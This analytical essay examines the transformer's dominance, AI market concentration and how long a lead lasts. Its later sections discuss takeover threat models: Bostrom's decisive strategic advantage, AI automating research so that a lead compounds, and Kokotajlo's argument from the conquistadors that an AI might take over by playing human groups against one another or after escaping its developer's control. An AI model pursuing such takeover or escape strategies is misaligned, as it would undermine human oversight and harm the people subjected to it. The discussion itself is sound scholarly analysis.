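In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its other merits. Graphics processors were built for video games but turned out to suit neural networks, and transformers better than recurrent networks. Success then attracted money for more data, software and specialised chips, which gave later researchers more reason to use the same method. W. Brian Arthur modelled increasing returns of this kind.

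Recent rivals to the transformer have been adapted to this hardware. State-space models, which are related to recurrent networks, also keep a running summary of the text. According to Tan and colleagues, the designers of one such model, Mamba-2, reformulated its calculations as operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors handle well. If a new design can run on existing chips, the earlier investment in transformers is a smaller obstacle to switching.

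Company control is a third explanation. Firms accounted for about 10% of participation in the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues studied, ten times their share in other fields. In equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, company research was less diverse on all three measures. It focused more on work that needs a lot of data and computation, and less on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning.

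But some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions. Companies also pay for the computation, so they have a strong reason to try cheaper designs. Company influence probably explains the focus on large neural networks better than it explains the choice of the transformer in particular.

### Mixed designs in 2026

Many developers now combine attention with a method that needs less computation. Tan and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba classified 58 model releases whose designs were public.

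| Period | Releases classified | Mixed designs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 (63%) |

They selected the releases by hand and defined mixed designs broadly enough to include models that combine attention to the whole text with attention to nearby tokens only. Most people would still call those models transformers.

Their list of 11 leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, allows a stricter count. In five of them, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen models, about three quarters of the layers that pass information between tokens use linear attention. Despite its name, linear attention works more like a recurrent network, because it compresses the earlier text into a running memory of fixed size. All 11 models have some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens. Companies with leading closed models publish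 much less about their designs, so those models may differ.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's Qwen team, explains why the team combined linear and full attention. Linear attention takes little computation on long texts, but its fixed-size memory makes it hard to reproduce every earlier detail exactly. The team therefore kept one full-attention layer in every four, and later replaced it with a version that uses only selected parts of the text. In a test of similarly sized models, the mixed design averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for full attention. It scored higher on eight of the nine but slightly lower on a set of coding problems.

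These are the developer's own figures, and the team warns that the test does not show which component caused each improvement. But the figures suggest that a mixed design can save money without sacrificing quality.

Some models use even less attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the smaller version of Nemotron-H, from the chipmaker Nvidia, has 24 state-space layers and only 4 attention layers. The Chinese company MiniMax moved in the other direction, from a mixture of linear and full attention to full attention in every layer, and later switched to a mixture of full and selective attention.

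Text diffusion models are a rival to next-word prediction. They begin with a passage of blanks or noise and fill in many positions at once, improving the whole passage over several rounds. This can be much faster than writing one token at a time. Google demonstrated one such model, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. Most of these models use a transformer, so the transformer could remain dominant even if they displaced next-word models.

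Hand-written rules are also still used, partly alongside neural networks. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from logical rules. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a language model to suggest steps and Lean to check them. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. Checkers remain useful because a single error in a long proof can be hard for a person to find.

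### The dispute over what comes next

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little of what people and animals learn by seeing and acting. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues a different approach. He wants systems with a world model, an internal model of how a situation will change, which they can use to predict the results of their actions and to plan.

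LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has an independent 1% chance of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 100 tokens stays on course 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption seems too strong, because models can detect and correct mistakes, and newer ones often do so while working through a problem.

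The case for further scaling began in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's average prediction error, or loss, fell by roughly 11% for each tenfold increase in computation, as long as its size and training data grew suitably. The improvement continued over many orders of magnitude with no obvious limit. But each further improvement requires ten times as much computation as the last, and lower loss does not guarantee better performance on useful tasks. In one of the Qwen team's experiments, loss kept falling while scores on other tests levelled off.

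Benchmark results count against forecasts that AI progress would soon hit a ceiling. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Five years later GPT-4o, a leading language model, solved only about 5% of them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more computation. On a harder version released in March 2025, the leading models at first scored in the low single digits, but the best passed 50% by that December.

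These results give both sides some support. Making models larger had achieved little on ARC, as the sceptics expected. Much of the later progress came from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. This changed how developers used language models more than it changed the models' architecture. The results are evidence against a low limit on what language models can do, but they don't settle whether the same methods will be enough for learning in the physical world.

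If LeCun is right, language models that predict the next word may lose their central place, but the transformer may keep its own. Several prototypes his group built at Meta used transformers to process images and video.

Publication trends only help a little in predicting a successor. Khanbayov and Kurban devised a warning sign based on a topic's newness, growth, size and spread across conferences. Of 71 topics it flagged in 2022, 19 (27%) had at least tripled their yearly number of papers at some point by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they followed. State-space models met the criteria in 2025, but with only 42 papers out of 19,800.

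Transformers would be clearly displaced only if most leading new models, open and closed, had no attention layers for several years while use of older transformers dwindled. One successful model without attention would not be enough, nor would a further rise in mixed designs that still depend on a few attention layers. It would help to define "transformer" in advance, since people may keep using the name for designs with very little attention.

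## Could one AI developer become dominant?

Nearly every leading AI company builds on the transformer, so the design's success doesn't help much in predicting which company, if any, will beat the rest. As of the end of 2026, no frontier developer (an organisation training AI models at or near the highest current capability) has come close to displacing its rivals. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is roughly level with Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes Claude. Google is third and a serious competitor.

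A lead in AI has usually lasted weeks or months before a rival caught up. The main reason this could change is that AI systems may soon do most of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months could then matter far more than it does now. The argument is coherent, but there is still little evidence for it. Having the best model is also very different from controlling an economy or a country.

### How concentrated the industry is

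Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the same sum of squared shares that Cederman and colleagues used for European territory, but calculated from percentages. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.6 in this example. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

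Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by a single economist, calculated the index for several layers of the industry.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
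| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

Lithography machines print the circuits, and packaging joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. By these figures, concentration is low among companies that make models and very high among their suppliers.

The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from one day's activity, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use many companies' models. Chinese developers had about 66% of that activity. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered OpenRouter as a source but rejected it because its users and models are limited and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses, such as banks, that buy directly from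 Anthropic.

The result is very different when measured by revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports third-quarter sales of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. If they were the only two sellers, the index would be about 5,300. To bring it below 1,800, other developers would need combined sales of nearly $20 billion, spread over many small firms. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners as revenue while OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. But the market for models is probably still highly concentrated by revenue.

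The index also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Akimitsu puts it at about 490 for the developers of frontier models released in 2025. China released 79 of those 164 models and the United States 68, which gives an index of about 4,000 from those two countries alone. Akimitsu reports 5,539 for 2026, based on only 23 models up to July.

TSMC and ASML sell to competing customers, so their monopolies do not make any AI developer dominant. The monopolies matter more because they could be used to stop a developer. Akimitsu points out that a higher price for an input barely matters if the input is a small share of a product's cost, but losing it can halt production. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price would add 0.1% to that cost. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

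### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder), OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and none after GPT-4's lasted much more than three months.

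Companies often replace their own best model, so they hold the lead for longer than their models do. Globaia, an independent website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4's release in March 2023. If that count is right, companies have held the lead for about three and a half months on average, or less than three without GPT-4's long first lead.

The margins are also small. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and another OpenAI model 162. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. By late November, the two companies were level at 174, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Both have to keep improving their models because new ones now arrive so often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major releases from Google, OpenAI,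 Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

Commercial leads have lasted longer, but they have changed hands too. Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, Anthropic's lead investment bank expected Anthropic to take in $53 billion, while OpenAI expected to take in $35 billion itself. Most of the difference came from agents that write software. ChatGPT still had far more users than Claude in April, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

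Even in early December, commentators disagreed about who the main rivals were. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) seems to refer to Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI falling behind. Eight days earlier, Parekh had used "two-horse race" for Anthropic and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter on 30 November, for the first time that year, though this is only one platform on one day.

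Any leader also has to stay ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The gap is wider for some skills. Later in the year Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

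These lags may be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the real gap is almost twice what the public tests show. It also notes that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable for the lag.

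### Why the industry might concentrate

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that the market for large AI models tends towards concentration because of economies of scale. Training a model is expensive, but the same model can serve any number of customers. If training costs $1 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with a billion customers has to recover only $1. The cost of training has also risen steeply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites estimates of about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

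Customers' use of a model can also help to improve it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models this feedback and finds a threshold above which the market tips towards one winner. For example, if data from extra customers increases a leader's advantage by 8% a month, while ageing data and rivals' progress reduce it by 5%, the advantage grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. If the rates are swapped, the advantage halves in about two years and the companies stay evenly matched. In the paper's model, a leader also loses value quickly if it stops improving, because customers care about how an AI model compares with the best alternative. The frequent changes of lead suggest that the industry has so far been below the threshold.

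Customers learn too, which can tie them to one supplier. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, consider a company that adapts a developer's model for its own product and gets better at it over time. Suppose that adapting an unfamiliar model costs $300,000, but experience has cut the cost of adapting the current supplier's next model to $100,000. Switching then makes sense only if a rival's model is worth at least $200,000 more to the company. If half of the experience carries over to the rival's model, that threshold falls to $100,000. Xu and colleagues find that if this learning is strong enough, the developer does best to charge little at first, so that customers build up experience and stay.

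Computing power is another barrier. Five large cloud companies own more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch. One of them, Google, also trains frontier models and designs its own chips. The total computing power of those chips shipped through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### What works against a single winner

Imitating a leading AI model costs much less than developing one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, first shown four months earlier. Grogan cites a training cost of under $6 million and concludes that training large models gives no lasting advantage. That conclusion is too strong, because the figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model and leaves out salaries, chips and earlier experiments. Grogan also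 claims that open models have reached the frontier, which Epoch's measurements contradict. Even so, open models lag by only four to eight months, which leaves a developer little time to profit from a better model before customers can get something similar almost free.

Google, Meta and OpenAI have already lost their early lead in open models. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Before late 2022, the three companies together had 40% to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17% of downloads and American ones 16%, with most of the rest going to individuals and online groups. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or a large company.

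However, the supply of open models depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Xu and colleagues note that Meta, long the best-known American supplier, introduced its Muse Spark model in 2026 without releasing the weights.

Switching also seems fairly easy for many customers. The coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers. Mint reports that many of the heaviest users have begun moving to cheaper models, and that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. Because many AI customers can choose again whenever a better model appears, an early lead is much less likely to become permanent than in Arthur's model of lock-in, where people choose once and never switch.

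The big cloud companies have also funded competing AI developers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, even though it competes with Google's own models. Governments also have reasons to support a second supplier, and China in particular is unlikely to let its companies fail just because an American model is slightly better. On economic grounds alone, a few large developers look much more likely than a single dominant one.

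### How a short lead could become permanent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that a single AI project could win. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it take control of the world. To assess whether a project could get that far ahead, Bostrom compared the usual gap between competing projects with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the gap is six months, several projects will go through a ten-year transition together, but the first project will probably finish a one-week transition before the next one starts.

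*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same argument in recent writing by researchers and company leaders. In this argument, AI systems first take over most of AI research. Progress then depends on how good those systems are, so the developer with the best ones improves fastest and its lead grows. It uses the lead to develop weapons and defences that nobody can match, and disarms its rivals or forces them to stop. The argument assumes that the developer can control its own AI. The paper also describes a separate group of experts who think it could not, in which case the developer would not win.

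The first part of this argument depends on how quickly research gets harder. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, describes this with r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software also lets it do more research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

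If r is 1.2, that factor is 0.89, so progress accelerates. Starting from four months, the doubling time would fall to one month after 12 doublings, which would take a little over two years. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19 and progress slows. The estimates of r are uncertain enough to allow either outcome. The formula leaves out new chips, which would speed up progress, and any shortage of computing power for experiments, which would slow it.

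### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that AI capability doubles every d months and a follower is L months behind. The leader's capability is then

2^(L/d)

times the follower's. A four-month lag makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
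| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 11 times | 128 times |

Past experience with short leads may therefore be a poor guide. The follower can stay four months behind, or even shorten that lag a little, while the difference in capability becomes enormous. But the follower will still reach the leader's present level in four months, unless the leader prevents it.

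The formula works for anything that grows exponentially. According to Epoch, the amount of new computing power sold doubles about every nine months. If a developer's chip purchases run four months behind a rival's, the rival gets 2^(4/9), or about 1.36, times as much computing power. Faster AI research would not change this ratio until it also sped up chip factories.

### Why capability is not power

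The usual doubling times describe the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Amadori and colleagues cite an estimate of seven months per doubling up to early 2025, and Globaia now gives four months. A system that can do two-day tasks is better than one that can do one-day tasks, but it isn't twice as powerful in any obvious sense. On Epoch's index, the gap between open and closed models is 8 points, which can't be turned into a ratio.

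Power also depends on things other than software, such as chips, factories, money, soldiers and allies. Suppose, for illustration, that what a developer or country can achieve is proportional to

(capability)^0.3 × (other resources)^0.7

A developer with 16 times its rival's capability but one third of the rival's other resources would achieve 2.30 × 0.46, or about 1.06, times as much as the rival. The exponents are invented, but in any formula of this kind, a large advantage in one input can make up for only a limited disadvantage in the rest.

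The formula could also understate a leader's power. A small improvement might cross an important threshold, for example by letting the leader break into the systems that control a rival's missiles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks superintelligent AI would defeat even a nuclear-armed state without serious losses. This seems much less certain than he suggests. To disarm a nuclear power, the attacker would have to find nearly every missile and submarine at the same moment, without a rehearsal, and it could lose a city through a single failure.

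### Is a feedback loop already under way?

OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, according to Epoch, which valued the usage at customer prices. This is good evidence that AI developers are rapidly adopting their own tools, but weaker evidence that research is speeding up, because the figures measure how much the researchers used the agents, not what they got from them. Monthly doubling can't last, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year.

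An older forecast by Anthropic is a more direct test. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The forecast concerns later generations of models, so it could still come true. But if being ahead had begun to help a company get further ahead, one company should have been widening its lead by late 2026. Instead, the top models were level, and open models were still only months behind.

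This test has two limitations. All the leading developers use AI in their research, so each could be speeding up without any of them gaining on the others. The scores also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could be further ahead than outsiders realised, and it would have good reason to withhold the model if its most valuable use was building the next one.

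### The conquistadors as a precedent

Small groups have occasionally conquered much larger societies without an overwhelming lead in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo described three such cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannon, but by 1513 he had taken key ports around the Indian Ocean.

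Kokotajlo thinks that somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest explain all three. The invaders knew how to find allies, take hostages and break promises at the right moment, and they won even while fighting among themselves. He concludes that an AI system could take over with only a modest advantage, perhaps by advising one group of people against another. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied the comparison to states in 2025, suggesting that if only one country had superintelligent AI, it might overpower the others as completely as the Spanish overpowered the Aztecs.

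The main objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in reply to the essay, is that smallpox had destroyed these societies. He added that Europeans took little of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that even if epidemics had cut the Native Americans' strength by 90%, the Spanish would still have beaten opponents about 1,000 times stronger, instead of 10,000 times.

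Barnett argued that a society that has lost most of its people and commanders to an epidemic has far less than a tenth of its former strength, because it can no longer organise itself. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized their emperor and allied with Tlaxcala. He at first said his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories.

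Kokotajlo is probably right that disease isn't the whole explanation, but his cases are all successes. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, and Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 men into Florida in 1528, of whom only four are known to have survived. A complete list of expeditions would still show that small forces sometimes won, but less reliably than his cases suggest.

The comparison also fits AI developers poorly because surprise, a large part of the conquistadors' advantage, would be much harder for a company to achieve. The Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Spain and had no time to learn how the Spanish fought. AI developers are watched constantly by each other and also by governments, and they hire each other's staff and can buy access to most of each other's models. The precedent might apply better to an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, since nobody would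 have experience of an opponent like that.

### Slow adoption as a limit on any leader

Some scholars think using a technology widely matters more than inventing it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, which takes decades. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy, in his account, largely because it trained many ordinary engineers who brought machine tools into one industry after another. By this reasoning, a country could have the best AI models and still lose ground to one that used slightly worse models more widely.

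*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies a similar argument to AI. They distinguish between improving a model, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI cautiously, since mistakes there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that any developer could quickly turn better models into power over everyone else.

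The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. If the forecast by Anthropic's bank is right, the company's revenue will have grown more than tenfold in a year, much faster than electricity spread through factories. But a few large customers account for an unusually high share of the spending on agents, and Mint reports that the heaviest users inside those companies are nearly always software engineers. Adoption has been very fast among software engineers and much slower in most other occupations.

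Cybersecurity is a useful test because attackers do not need anyone's permission to adopt AI. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This suggests that a more capable model did not quickly cause widespread harm, though a survey of the public would probably miss attacks on companies or governments.

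The argument from slow adoption is strongest against the idea that a developer could take over the economy by selling AI. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because a developer can use its own models for AI research immediately, without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Ding and the two computer scientists could reply that the developer would still have to apply the results in the outside world, where building chip factories and re-equipping armies takes years. So the disagreement is largely about how much a developer could do with software alone.

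### Governments and pauses

Governments can take business away from a leader without bringing it down. In February 2026 the American government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, according to Grogan, and Anthropic went to court in March. Demand from software companies outweighed the loss of the government's business, and by the third quarter Anthropic's sales were 70% higher than OpenAI's. In November it went public in an offering that Mint expected to raise $90 billion, the largest sum ever.

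A government could do more by controlling chips, since so few companies make them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which probably helps American developers keep their lead. But some chips still get through. Epoch found a pattern in trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

Rules meant to weaken a leader can also backfire. Xu and colleagues examine a law that forces a developer to publish everything that would help customers adapt its model. Because the information also makes it easier to switch to a rival, the developer may stop trying to keep its customers and raise its price instead, which can leave customers worse off overall. In the same analysis, a subsidy for using AI can lead the developer to raise its price by more than the subsidy. These results are theoretical, and the disclosure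 rules in the European Union and California require much less than full openness.

The effect of a pause on the leader depends on who else pauses. If a developer is two months ahead and stops training for three months while its rivals continue, it ends up a month behind. The median leading model stays on top for only about seven weeks, so a company that pauses even briefly will often lose the lead. A developer that delays only a model's release, and keeps using the model for research, may lose customers but not its technical lead.

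If all the leading developers paused together, they would stay in roughly the same order. If the pause applied only to the most capable models, smaller companies might catch up, because they could keep improving their models until they reached the limit. But rules that covered everyone and required expensive safety tests or a licence could protect the existing leaders from newcomers. Such rules might still be justified, because their safety benefits could outweigh the lost competition.

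A government might also help its country's leading AI developer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies might turn superior AI into a lasting advantage over autocracies. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", in which Fukuyama's hopes for liberal democracy come true. The winner would then be a group of states rather than a company, and its members would have to keep cooperating after they had won.

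A company that seemed close to a decisive advantage would probably attract its own government's attention first. The company depends on that government for electricity, permits and physical protection, and its staff and data centres are within reach of the police. Lasting dominance through AI is therefore more plausible for a state than for a company. Amadori and colleagues point out, however, that even a state that won might not remain internally stable.
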